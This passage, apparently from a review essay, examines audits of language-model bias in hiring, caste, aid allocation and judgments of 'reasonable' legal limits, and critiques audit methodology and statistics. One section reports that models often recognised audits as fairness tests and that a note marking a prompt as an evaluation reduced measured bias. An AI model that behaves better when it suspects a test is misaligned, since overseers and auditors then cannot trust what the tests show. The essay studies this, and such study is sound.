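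The significance of a gap in percentage points depends on the approval rate. GPT-3.5-turbo's race gap is almost identical to the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among employers. Those employers contacted only about a quarter of applicants, so their gap was equal to 9% of the contact rate for Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of applicants, so its gap reduced approvals for Black-coded names by only about 2%. But the model rejected Black-coded applicants about a quarter more often than White-coded ones.

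A gap near zero can also occur when names affect individual answers. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but 871 favoured the White-coded name and 904 the Black-coded one, so they almost cancelled out. The model may have reacted to particular names, or some applicants may have been such close calls that any small change tipped the answer. Swapping one White-coded name for another would show how often a change of name alters the answer when race stays the same, but the audit did not test this.

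GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the two tests used very similar profiles. The paper does not explain the difference.

### Did post-training reverse the bias?

Gao and colleagues think post-training probably caused the reversal. On their account, the oldest model reproduced a preference for White applicants from its pre-training text, later post-training pushed models towards favouring minority applicants, and better methods then moved them towards neutrality. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and suggested post-training as the cause.

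OpenAI's models fit this account well. Their race gap went from +2.12 in 2023 to −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026. But GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black-coded names, so newer models are not always closer to neutral. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had a much smaller gap than the earlier Llama-3.1-8B, but it is also almost nine times as large a model, so its size or its training could explain the difference.

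The evidence for the first step is even weaker, because GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023, and its preference may not have been typical of its time. GPT-3.5 had also already gone through post-training with human feedback, so the explanation has to be that developers changed post-training rather than introduced it.

Gao and colleagues also report that models with a larger race gap tended to have a larger gender gap in the same direction, which would make sense if one training process had shifted both. But this pattern depends entirely on GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation across the 13 models with both results is about 0.31, and it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku, for instance, strongly favoured women but showed no clear preference on race.

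Other audits of GPT-3.5 produced conflicting results. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two CV-screening audits of the same version of ChatGPT 3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. If tests of one version can differ this much, a change between model generations measured with a single prompt is hard to interpret.

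Systems that work differently may not show the reversal. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) tested retrieval models, which convert CVs and job descriptions into lists of numbers and rank the CVs by how closely they match. These models preferred White-associated names in 85.1% of cases. This is loosely consistent with the post-training explanation, because a system that only measures similarity needs less of the training that teaches an assistant how to behave. It also shows that the results for chat models do not apply to every hiring tool that uses a language model.

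The post-training hypothesis is plausible, but Gao and colleagues did not observe any model's training. A direct test would be to run the same audit on one model before and after post-training. A preference for Black-coded names that appeared only afterwards would be much stronger evidence than a comparison between models that differ in many other ways.

### When race and gender combine

Average gaps can hide opposite effects on different people. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs for entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. The study assigned work experience, education, skills and names at random, rather than using identical pairs, so that the groups would be equally qualified on average.

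The results that An and colleagues published for GPT-3.5 in a 2024 preprint show why it matters to look at both traits together. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, White women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower. If the groups are equally large, averaging over men and women gives

race gap = (0.379 − 0.303) / 2 − (0.223 + 0) / 2 ≈ −0.07

The model favoured Black women over White women, but White men over Black men. These preferences nearly cancelled out, so an auditor who looked only at race would find a gap of less than a tenth of a point against Black applicants.

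Even an average difference of a third of a point on a scale of 100 can matter at a cut-off, because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. An average difference of 0.3 would result if 6 applicants in every 100 dropped by five points. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with otherwise similar White men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass, White women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

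The pattern was similar for jobs held mostly by men and those held mostly by women, and it remained when the researchers added a full job advert to the instructions. The preference for women was stronger for applicants from California and New York than for those from Florida, Georgia and Texas. The researchers treat this difference as only suggestive, because they used five states and did not mention politics in the prompt.

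All five models scored women higher, and most scored Black men lower than White men, according to the researchers' summary in VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) also found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry.

These results conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. One team asked for a score and the other for a "yes" or "no", and they used different CVs and instructions. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. The conflict weakens the claim that gender bias reversed between model generations, since GPT-3.5 already favoured women by An and colleagues' measure. The findings on race are easier to reconcile. Gao and colleagues report an average over men and women, so a model that favours Black-coded names overall could still penalise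 Black men.

### Caste, qualifications and a newer set of models

In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested whether models respond to relevant qualifications as well as to names. They used descriptions of 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. For each job, they wrote a CV with all the required qualifications, then made versions with up to three of these removed or up to three desirable extras added. Four models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) judged each of the 210 CVs 20 times.

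When the researchers asked for a score from 0 to 100, removing three required qualifications lowered every model's average score in at least 13 of the 14 jobs. When they asked for a shortlist-or-reject decision instead, Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted the weaker CV less often in only two jobs, and MiniMax-M3 in only five. For one software job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5, yet it still shortlisted the applicant every time. One-word answers can therefore fail to show things that influence a model. This is a reason to be careful with the "no gap" results in Gao and colleagues' audit, although the audit's very large number of pairs makes small effects easier to detect.

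The researchers then added names. Some surnames came from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects because of a long history of exclusion, and others came from outside these groups. The researchers found no statistically significant link between surname type and the models' scores or shortlisting decisions.

Some individual scores still differed by more than 20 points. GPT-OSS-120B gave both "Pooja Nadar", whose surname is in the protected category, and "Pooja Duraisamy", whose surname is not, a score of 85 on the full CV for a software job. When the researchers removed two required qualifications, Nadar's score dropped to 55 and Duraisamy's to 78. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored "Rahul Damor", who has the protected surname, at 30 and "Rahul Tiwari" at 70 for a surgeon's job, after giving both 72 on the full CV. In a third example, Nemotron-3-Ultra instead scored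 the applicant with the protected surname 23 points higher.

Roy and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and a search through thousands of scores will always find some extreme differences, so the examples do not show caste bias. They do suggest that two equally qualified people can get very different scores, perhaps more often when a CV leaves room for doubt. An applicant who scored 30 would have good reason to complain even if the average score for their caste were fair.

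A parallel test used first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. Roy and colleagues compared every combination of group and gender and found 29 significant differences, all of them in Nemotron-3-Ultra. That model's median score for one surgeon's CV was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The other three models showed no significant differences, but the researchers warn that this does not prove those models are neutral.

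The same models showed strong associations when the researchers asked them to invent names for people in various jobs. Only 8% to 11% of the surnames came from the protected castes and tribes, which make up about 29% of the population. Almost none of the orthopaedic surgeons had women's names, but more than 90% of the obstetricians and gynaecologists did. As with the Chilean surnames, a model's associations poorly predicted its average decisions about applicants whose qualifications it could see.

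### What swapping a name cannot detect

The wording of a CV, like the name on it, can suggest the applicant's gender to a screener. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers pick up such signals, and that women who use less feminine language in cover letters are less likely to get jobs in male-dominated fields. An auditor who changes Maria to Mark but leaves the wording alone can miss this kind of preference. In the dialect experiments, models likewise judged people by how they wrote without being told their race.

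Human employers do not react to every such signal. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States* notes that two-year college degrees and membership of political or academic clubs made no significant difference in Kline and colleagues' experiment. Employers were, however, 0.6 percentage points less likely to contact applicants over 40.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured models' stated views on some of these less visible traits in *BiasLab*. They asked ten models, in 12 languages, how much they agreed with statements about work. They also presented each statement in reverse, so that a model that agreed with everything would not appear to hold a view. The scores run from −2 to +2.

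All ten models leaned towards the view that people with gaps in their employment perform as well as people without them, with scores from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.78 for GPT-5.2. Nine leaned, mostly weakly, towards hiring older workers over younger ones. All ten rated hiring with AI's help above hiring by people alone, so a firm should be wary of asking a model whether to use AI in hiring.

These opinions about groups may not match the models' decisions about applicants. For example, GPT-5.2 might say that career gaps do not matter and still leave Maria off the shortlist because she has one.

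Preferences about "fit" are the hardest to detect by swapping names, because they can apply equally to everyone. Suppose a model is as biased against lacrosse players as the law firm's manager was. An auditor submits Blake's CV under a White-coded name and then under a Black-coded one, and the model rejects both, so the pair adds nothing to *b* or *c*. The model could reject every lacrosse player and still have a race gap of zero.

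Such a preference can still affect groups unequally, since people from different backgrounds tend to play different sports. Gao and colleagues' design cannot detect this because both applicants in a pair have the same history. An auditor could replace lacrosse with football instead of changing the name, but would then have to decide whether a sport is a legitimate reason to choose someone, which is what the two managers disagreed about.

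That disagreement helped Blake, because one firm wanted what another had rejected. If both firms gave the same model the same brief instructions, Blake would probably get the same answer from each. Hiring software can reach a great many employers. Gao and colleagues say that Workday, which faces a US class action over its screening tools, supplies virtually all Fortune 500 companies. Many employers could then judge an applicant by an idea of fit that once belonged to a single firm.

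## How do models share out aid, and how far does the test shape the result?

Donors choosing among appeals on a crowdfunding site have no written rules to follow, so they rely on norms. Suppose two people each need $1,000 for rent. One lost their job when a factory closed, and the other lost theirs through drinking. Many donors would rather help the first. Social scientists call this a judgment of deservingness. Researchers have studied such judgments in people for more than two decades, so they know roughly what pattern to look for in a language model.

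### Five criteria for deserving help

According to *Which criteria guide constructions of 'deservingness' in public policy?* (Policy & Politics, 2025), Wim van Oorschot identified in 2000 five criteria people use to judge who deserves help, and later research has confirmed them. Control is whether people brought their hardship on themselves. Attitude is whether they seem grateful. Reciprocity is whether they have given something to others, for example by paying taxes. Identity is how similar they are to the person judging them, and need is how badly off they are.

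Knotz, Gandenberger and colleagues (2021), in *A Recast Framework for Welfare Deservingness Perceptions*, objected that some of these criteria overlap. For instance, looking for a job could count as both a grateful attitude and an attempt to give something back. They limited attitude to expressions of gratitude and made current effort a separate criterion. They then tested the new list on 360 people in the United States and 400 in Germany. Each person read descriptions of eight invented unemployed men, whose details varied at random, and chose how much each man should receive as a percentage of his old salary.

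In both countries, people gave a man who had resigned about ten percentage points less than one whose company had laid him off. They reduced the benefit by about as much if he wasn't looking for work. They gave more to a man who had paid social security contributions for eight years instead of one, but whether he was thankful for the benefit made almost no difference. They also gave less to most immigrants than to natives, although Mexicans in the American sample and Austrians in the German one received as much as natives. The criteria therefore describe how people judge, including their prejudices, but don't establish how anyone ought to.

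### Blame and names in 600 appeals

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tests whether language models follow the same pattern. Lukk wrote 75 appeals by hand, using 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns as a guide to length and content. The appeals cover 15 situations involving medical bills, rent or education, with five versions of each that differ in the cause of the need. Adding names that suggest one of four racial or ethnic groups and one of two genders produced 600 appeals. The cause varies control, the name varies identity, and the type of aid varies need. Every appeal closes with similar thanks, which holds attitude constant.

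In one appeal for help with rent, the writer has lost most of their shifts because they have no working car. One version doesn't explain why. In the others, an accident wrecked the car, the writer ignored engine trouble until it broke down, the writer crashed it and was charged with drink-driving, or the writer crashed it, was charged with drink-driving and has since started counselling.

Fourteen models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked sets of two, four or five appeals, and divided $10,000 among the appeals in each set. The prompts allowed only numbers as answers and included no criterion beyond "funding priority". The table shows how the cause of the need affected how the models divided the money when a set contained all five versions of one appeal under names from the same group.

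| Comparison | Example | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside cause over own choice | Accident, not neglected engine | +$469 | $336 to $603 |
| Own choice over stigmatised cause | Neglected engine, not drink-driving | +$691 | $543 to $840 |
| Stigmatised cause with reform over the same cause without it | Drink-driver in counselling, not one who isn't | +$795 | $355 to $1,234 |

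These differences are large relative to an equal share of $2,000, but Grok 4.20 inflates the last one. It gave reformed claimants $3,508 more than unreformed ones, while the average for the other 13 models, weighted equally, is about $586. Every model favoured the less blameworthy claimant in all three comparisons and all three tasks, except that Mistral Large's ratings were nearly the same whether the cause was external or the claimant's own choice.

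Names had much smaller effects, and their direction depended on the task. In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 positions lower than White claimants, which is equivalent to finishing one place lower in about one set out of fifteen. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions lower, with an interval that just includes zero, and Black claimants did about as well as White ones. So the effect reversed for Asian claimants and perhaps for Hispanic ones, while Black claimants only lost their advantage. Gender made no detectable difference to the ratings.

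Lukk argues that such format effects could explain why earlier audits of the same models produced conflicting results. The finding is also consistent with Bai and colleagues' tests, in which GPT-4 showed more bias when comparing two people than when judging one at a time.

### Equal splits and the rise from $36 to $121

Lukk presented the sets in two ways. A transparent audit makes the compared trait plainly the only difference, so a model might see one rent appeal four times, signed by Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim. A disguised audit hides the trait among other differences by giving each name a different story. To keep any group from always getting the saddest story, Lukk rotated names and stories across sets, as in this pattern:

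| Set | First place in the list | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White, story 1 | Black, story 2 | Hispanic, story 3 | Asian, story 4 |
| 2 | Black, story 3 | White, story 4 | Asian, story 1 | Hispanic, story 2 |
| 3 | Hispanic, story 4 | Asian, story 3 | White, story 2 | Black, story 1 |
| 4 | Asian, story 2 | Hispanic, story 1 | Black, story 4 | White, story 3 |

Each group gets every story once and every place in the list once, a design called a Graeco-Latin square. No single set looks like a test of race, but an effect of race should still show up across all the sets.

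In the transparent audits, most models gave everyone the same amount. The median model split the money equally in every set that varied race or gender. Grok 4.20 was the main exception, with equal splits in only about a third of the race sets. Some models also tried to treat everyone equally in the ranking task by giving two or more claimants the same rank. The task did not allow ties, so Lukk had to count these answers as invalid.

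In the disguised audits, the median model split the money equally in only 2% of the race sets and 28% of the gender sets. The average gap between White claimants and each other group rose from $36 to $121, and the average gender gap rose from $25 to $102. Lukk concludes that transparent audits understate the disparities models produce in more realistic conditions.

Noise could explain part of this rise. Lukk averaged the absolute size of the gap across models, ignoring which group came out ahead, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. If one model happens to favour White claimants by $100 and another happens to favour Black claimants by $100, the average is $100, even if neither gap would appear in a repeat test.

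To estimate the size of this effect, suppose names make no difference at all. Let *s* be the standard deviation, from one set to the next, of the difference between what the White and Black claimants receive. Over *n* sets, chance alone produces an average absolute gap of about

expected gap from noise ≈ 0.8 × s / √n

Each model received 120 disguised race sets. For a model that always gives out $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 without regard to race, *s* is about $1,826 and the expected gap is about $133, which is more than the $121 that Lukk observed.

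This example exaggerates the noise, because the rotation cancels the effects of a good story or a good place in the list. If stories and places accounted for three-quarters of the variation in the amounts, noise would still produce a gap of about $67. At 95%, the gap would be about $30. The published figures do not show which is closer. In a transparent audit, a model that splits the aid equally has no noise, because *s* is zero. Disguising the audit would therefore raise the measured gap even for a model with no racial preference.

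Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) made a related mistake in an early draft of *AgentFairBench*. They divided the range of six groups' scores by the difference between two runs on identical input, and took the result, about 2.4, as a sign of substantial bias. But six random numbers usually spread out further than two. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the expected ranges are 2.534σ and 1.128σ, so the ratio would be about 2.25 with no bias. They later corrected this by comparing the range of six groups with the range of six noisy repeats. Lukk published every response, so anyone could make a similar check by shuffling the race labels and recalculating the gap.

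Measures that track direction suggest a smaller increase. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) recalculated the Asian ranking penalty from Lukk's data and got 0.050 positions in transparent sets and 0.075 in disguised ones. That is a 50% increase, while the dollar gap grew more than threefold, although rankings and dollar amounts may behave differently.

Disguising the test also narrows the difference between the effects of blame and race. When each version of the cause came with a different story, the median model gave only $165 more to claimants whose need had an outside cause than to those whose own choice had caused it, not far above the $121 average gap for race. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the first is a median from a subset of the appeals and the second is an average of absolute gaps. The effect of blame is still much better established,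 because it ran in the same direction in nearly every model and task.

### Does the reversal occur in hiring, lending and triage?

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They took 12 job applications, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases from Morla and colleagues' collection and added Lukk's 40 names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, rated each case, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked cases in sets of four. The study used 40,726 requests, including follow-up tests.

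The researchers planned 36 comparisons across four groups, three kinds of decision and three formats. Even if names had no effect, about two of these would look significant at the usual 5% level, so the researchers applied a stricter threshold. None of the comparisons met it. The main test, chosen in advance, was whether the effect of a Black name in hiring differs between rating and ranking. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.17, so the test could not rule out a reversal as large as Lukk's.

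A null result like this may mean that there is no effect or that the test was too weak to find one. Vohra and Ravikiran used several methods to distinguish the two, including adding a known bias to the triage rankings and checking whether their analysis recovered it. The analysis estimated an added effect of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated an added effect of 0.10, about the size of the effects in dispute, as 0.08, but with too much uncertainty to rule out zero.

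They also split names of the same race and gender into arbitrary placebo groups. Any "bias" between these groups must be false, so comparing them shows how often the method produces false alarms.

Vohra and Ravikiran's strongest evidence comes from equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is smaller than a size chosen beforehand, rather than whether it differs from zero. They used the sizes Lukk had reported, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. For hiring, their data put the rating gap between Black and White names at no more than 0.084 points. Their first 150 sets per model were too few to reach a conclusion about rankings, so they added 600 more, which put the ranking gap at no more than 0.052 positions. They reported this extension separately because they decided on it after seeing the first estimate.

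Parts of the null result are inconclusive. In lending and triage, the ranking tests could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, so they could easily have missed one of 0.067. In hiring, the ranking test puts a tight bound on the gap between Black and White names, but Lukk's ranking penalty fell on Asian claimants. The ratings may also contain a real but smaller advantage for Black names, which gained 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending. These gains are about half of what Lukk found, and both intervals exclude zero before the correction for multiple comparisons.

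Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed equal ranks, while Lukk required a strict order, which might reveal a weak preference that a tie would hide. Their disguised sets mixed stronger and weaker applications, while Lukk tried to write appeals that were about equally deserving. A name is unlikely to change the order when one applicant is clearly better than another, so a small preference would show up more easily among Lukk's appeals, as it would among the eleven qualified applicants for the office manager's job.

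When the researchers ran Lukk's own aid appeals on their five models, Asian claimants came 0.064 positions lower in the rankings and Black claimants gained 0.193 points in the ratings. Both results match Lukk's in direction, but both intervals include zero. Something about the aid appeals may produce the reversal, but this is still a conjecture. Changes in the models could also matter, since *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found that a model called by the same identifier a year later had a significantly different pattern of bias.

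An applicant's place in the list mattered at least as much as any name that Vohra and Ravikiran tested. Applicants listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference was too uncertain to show that position matters more. A careful audit rotates the order to cancel out this advantage, but an employer who pastes in applications alphabetically would consistently favour surnames early in the alphabet.

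The researchers also found an error in one of their follow-up tests. After they reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to lose 0.32 rating points, but their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones paired with White names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording fell to 0.01 points.

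### Why models give equal shares

Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may recognise an audit and give the socially desirable answer, or they may react to a format that resembles bias tests in their training. Equal shares may also be correct when two appeals differ only in a name. Lukk links the behaviour to protected attributes because the models hardly ever split equally (median 3%) when appeals differed only in the cause of the need, even though that contrast was just as obvious.

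The cause of a person's need is a poor control because it is relevant to the decision. Many people think it fair to give less to someone who crashed while drunk, and a model that does the same would give unequal shares whether or not it had learned to be careful about race. A proper control has to be a trait that is as irrelevant to the decision as a name but isn't tied to a protected characteristic such as race.

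Vohra and Ravikiran included such a control, showing the models identical applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models ranked the applicants equally every time, as they did when only race differed. This counts against the idea that models treat applicants equally only when the difference between them is a protected attribute. The comparison is imperfect, because the instructions allowed ties and the task was ranking applicants, not dividing money. Treating identical cases equally also doesn't imply a general preference for equality. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), most of 20 models distributing tasks in a simulated community favoured total output even though this produced severe inequality.

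The hobby result does not rule out the possibility that the models gave ties because they recognised a test. When the researchers showed the models their earlier requests and asked an open question about the purpose of those requests, the models described 89% of the race sets as fairness or bias tests, and the same share of the hobby or neighbourhood sets. Identical applications always came with a recognisable test, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two caused the ties.

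The wording of the question strongly affected how often models seemed to recognise disguised audits. When models chose the purpose from a list that included a fairness test, they picked the fairness test for 70% of the disguised sets and 74% of the placebo sets, which contained no contrast of race or gender. When they had to describe the purpose in their own words, they identified only 2% of the disguised sets as fairness tests, so they seem to have chosen that answer because it was on the list.

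*Value Leakage* (2026) provides more direct evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. It measured how far models' own values biased their answers in a donation task. Adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this bias in almost all the models tested. Without the note, most models showed little sign of suspecting a test, although Kimi and Qwen models often showed signs of suspecting one. A model that recognises a test may therefore look less biased than it would be in use, but this does not show that such recognition caused Lukk's equal splits.

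### Does acting as an agent change the result?

Many organisations now use models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and pass their decisions on to other software. A small bias could grow over these steps. Morla and colleagues tested for this in hiring, lending and medical triage, using names that suggested White, Black or Hispanic men and women. They told a model to decide directly, to reason step by step first, or to play both an advocate and a sceptical reviewer, or they let it ask for more information. Other prompts added the same amount of text as the reasoning instruction but did not ask for reasoning.

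Across four models and 7,909 decisions, bias did not grow steadily as the instructions became more agent-like. Four of the 34 combinations of model, type of decision and instruction showed a statistically significant difference between groups. All four were in hiring, two with direct decisions and two with the imagined panel. Applicants with white men's names scored lowest in each, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that most recent models slightly favour women and Black applicants.

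The yes-or-no decisions also differed in one of the four combinations, where a Claude Sonnet model advanced 50% of the applications with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The ratio of the two rates is 0.77, below the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use to flag possible discrimination. But this result is based on only 24 invented profiles, and no other combination fell below the threshold.

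Despite the benchmark's name, the models hardly acted as agents. Each decision was a single request to a model, the same model played both members of the panel, and a model that asked for more information never received any. The experiment could detect large effects fairly reliably but would often have missed moderate ones. Vohra and Ravikiran also had models submit decisions through function calls, the format in which agents pass instructions to software, and found no detectable change. Neither experiment tested an agent that looks up information, remembers earlier cases and acts on its own conclusions, so bias might still build up over a longer task.

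### Should a model copy human views of deservingness?

Larger models generally followed the human pattern more closely. The effect of blame averaged 1.33 standard deviations over four comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.46 for the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Lukk describes the result as agreement with a known human habit and warns against treating a high score as a sign of fairness.

One argument for having models copy people is that donors and taxpayers provide the money, and they may stop if they think it goes to the wrong claimants. Rewarding someone for starting treatment also seems reasonable to many people. But people also take identity into account. Participants in Knotz and colleagues' experiment gave less to most immigrants, and a model that copied them completely would discriminate too. Anyone who wants a model to follow the public on blame but not on nationality is already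 using a standard of fairness other than public opinion.

People also disagree about how much each criterion should count. *Deservingness heuristics drive redistributive choices* (2025) sorted participants into those who responded strongly to a recipient's effort, those who responded less, and those who mainly looked after themselves. Factors unrelated to the claimant can also affect people's decisions. People recommend more public assistance when they feel sad, and in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), many models did the same after a prompt that evoked sadness.

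Public institutions can instead agree on priorities openly. US homelessness services must take vulnerability into account, and many communities score it with a questionnaire. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) compared language models with both ordinary people and these official scores. They first asked eight models which household in each of ten pairs should get scarce long-term housing. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, all except GPT-3.5-turbo mostly chose the household at lower risk, the opposite of putting the most vulnerable first. Some people in an earlier experiment had made the same choice, presumably because the help seemed more likely to last.

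Pokharel and colleagues then had two models rank real households in St. Louis from their questionnaire answers. To protect privacy, they used only models small enough to run on their own computers. The rankings bore almost no relation to the official scores, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two runs of the same model on the same households also agreed poorly, with correlations from 0.03 to 0.48. Both models are old and weak by current standards, so newer ones may be more consistent. Critics have also found the official scores biased against some groups, and for families and young people the scores barely predicted whom caseworkers helped. But the official scores are public, so people can challenge and change them.

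An institution that doesn't want blame to affect aid may find it hard to get a model to ignore it. In one variation, Lukk told the models to favour whoever would benefit most from the money. In the disguised sets, the median advantage for claimants whose situation had an outside cause, over those whose own choice had caused it, rose from $165 to $280. Asking the models who was most deserving raised it to $381.

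## Whose idea of reasonable conduct do models apply?

Courts also judge people by shared expectations, usually through the word "reasonable". A landlord must give reasonable notice before entering a tenant's flat, and the police may hold a driver at the roadside for a reasonable time. The law often doesn't specify how many hours or minutes are reasonable, but researchers can still check whether a model's answers look like a sample of people's answers and, if not, whose answers they most resemble.

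### Comparing answers when none is correct

Patel and colleagues put 25 such questions to 500 people and 26 models. About half of the people gave the quantity they thought reasonable, and the rest gave the one they thought ideal. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and came from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model answered every question 20 times, which produced up to 520 model answers per question to compare with about 230 human ones.

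Comparing averages can miss differences between people's answers and a model's. Suppose five people think a landlord should give 12, 24, 24, 48 and 72 hours' notice, and a model asked five times answers 24 every time. The median, or middle answer, is 24 for both, but only the people's answers vary. Patel and colleagues therefore ran three tests on each question.

One test compares spread, using each answer's distance from its group's median. In the example, people's answers are 16.8 hours from their median on average, while the model's all equal its median. Another test compares the full distributions by measuring the largest gap between the share of people's answers and the share of the model's answers that fall at or below the same number of hours. In the example, this happens at 24 hours, which covers 60% of people's answers and 100% of the model's, a gap of 40 percentage points.

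The last test compares direction. It imagines drawing one model answer, M, and one human answer, H, at random, and calculates

p = P(M > H) + ½ P(M = H)

A value of 0.5 means neither group tends to give higher numbers. In the example, the model's 24 is higher than one of the five human answers and equals two others, so p = 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.4. The model therefore tends to answer slightly lower than the humans, although the medians are equal.

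After a correction for multiple tests, spread differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, shape on 23 and direction on 19. All three differed on 16 questions. But with hundreds of answers per question, even modest differences become statistically significant. The direction score was above 0.8 or below 0.2 on only four questions. None of the tests found a significant difference on how long a building project may overrun, or on how many inappropriate comments a colleague may make before someone reports them. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly track human judgment.

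The models' answers were usually more uniform than people's. Nearly all were 24 hours for a landlord's notice, and most were $50 for a permit to demonstrate in a park. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard like a rule. They published the typical distance from the median for 22 questions. The models' answers varied less than people's on 13, equally on four and more on five. One of the five was about how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal, where the typical distance was 60 days for models and 8 for people.

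### Ten days or ninety

That question also produced the largest gap between people and models. The table lists it with the other questions for which Patel and colleagues reported both medians. The last column gives the direction score as a percentage.

| Question | People's median | Models' median | Chance that the model's answer is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days | 94% |
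| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 79% |
| Ban on working for a competitor (non-compete clause) | 6 months | 12 months | 78% |
| Police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes | 66% |
| GPS tracking of a suspect's car without a warrant | 1 week | 2 weeks | 62% |
| Likelihood that a company liable for pollution pollutes again | 50% | 30% | 29% |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 17% |

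(The GPS question asked for weeks, although the paper's discussion gives the two medians in days.)

The figure of 90 days may come from US immigration law, which gives the government 90 days to carry out a removal order. That number probably appears many times in the legal texts used to train models. Similarly, California law presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord. The models may have repeated legal limits, while most people in the survey probably didn't know either figure and went by their own sense of what is fair. Patel and colleagues think the answers are unlikely to be in the training text in the way that a senator's minimum age is, and nobody has tested whether the models took them from these laws. Wherever the figure comes from, the effect on a detainee would be the same, because an official who asked a typical model would be told that 90 days is reasonable.

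The questions left out context that a court would have, such as why the police had stopped the driver or whether a storm had delayed the builders. Patel and colleagues chose questions without context because earlier surveys had used them and because members of the public often ask chatbots this way. People had no more context than the models did, so the missing context alone can't explain why people and models answered differently.

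The models had an extra instruction to give a number without any reasoning. This may have mattered little. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) found that more reasoning effort made no detectable difference to how most reasoning models applied everyday rules, such as a ban on dogs in a restaurant. But a model deciding about detention might give a different number if it had to justify its answer.

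### Do models favour governments and companies?

Patel and colleagues suggest that the models' answers favour the government. Five of their questions involve a conflict between the state and an individual. On four of them, the models' answers allowed longer traffic stops, detention, tracking and waits for trial than people's answers did. On the fifth, the models' answers favoured the protester by setting a lower price for a demonstration permit. If a coin toss decided the direction of each gap, at least four of the five would favour the state about 19% of the time (6/32). The gap on each question is well established, but five questions are too few to establish a general leaning.

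The evidence that the models lean towards companies is more mixed. They accepted less spending on safety, longer non-compete clauses and higher interest rates on loans. But they also accepted fewer data breaches at a technology company and smaller unexpected costs from a builder on a $10,000 contract.

The models' answer to the pollution question could be lenient or strict. Patel and colleagues interpret the models' 30% as trust in the company, because people said 50%. But the question asked for a "reasonable" likelihood of polluting again, and someone who takes that to mean an acceptable likelihood would give a low number to be strict. A low number of data breaches seems strict for the same reason. Patel and colleagues also asked some people for ideal quantities, to test whether models drift towards the ideal, but they chart those answers without drawing a conclusion from them.

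They also acknowledge that they did not write the questions to detect political or commercial leanings, so they decided which side each answer favoured after seeing the results. Evidence from criminal trials suggests that models do not generally side with the state. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, models returned guilty verdicts 21% of the time and people 49%, whereas a model that favoured the state would be expected to convict more often. The models may instead readily accept detention and surveillance but require strong proof to convict, as the law often does.

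### Whose answers come closest?

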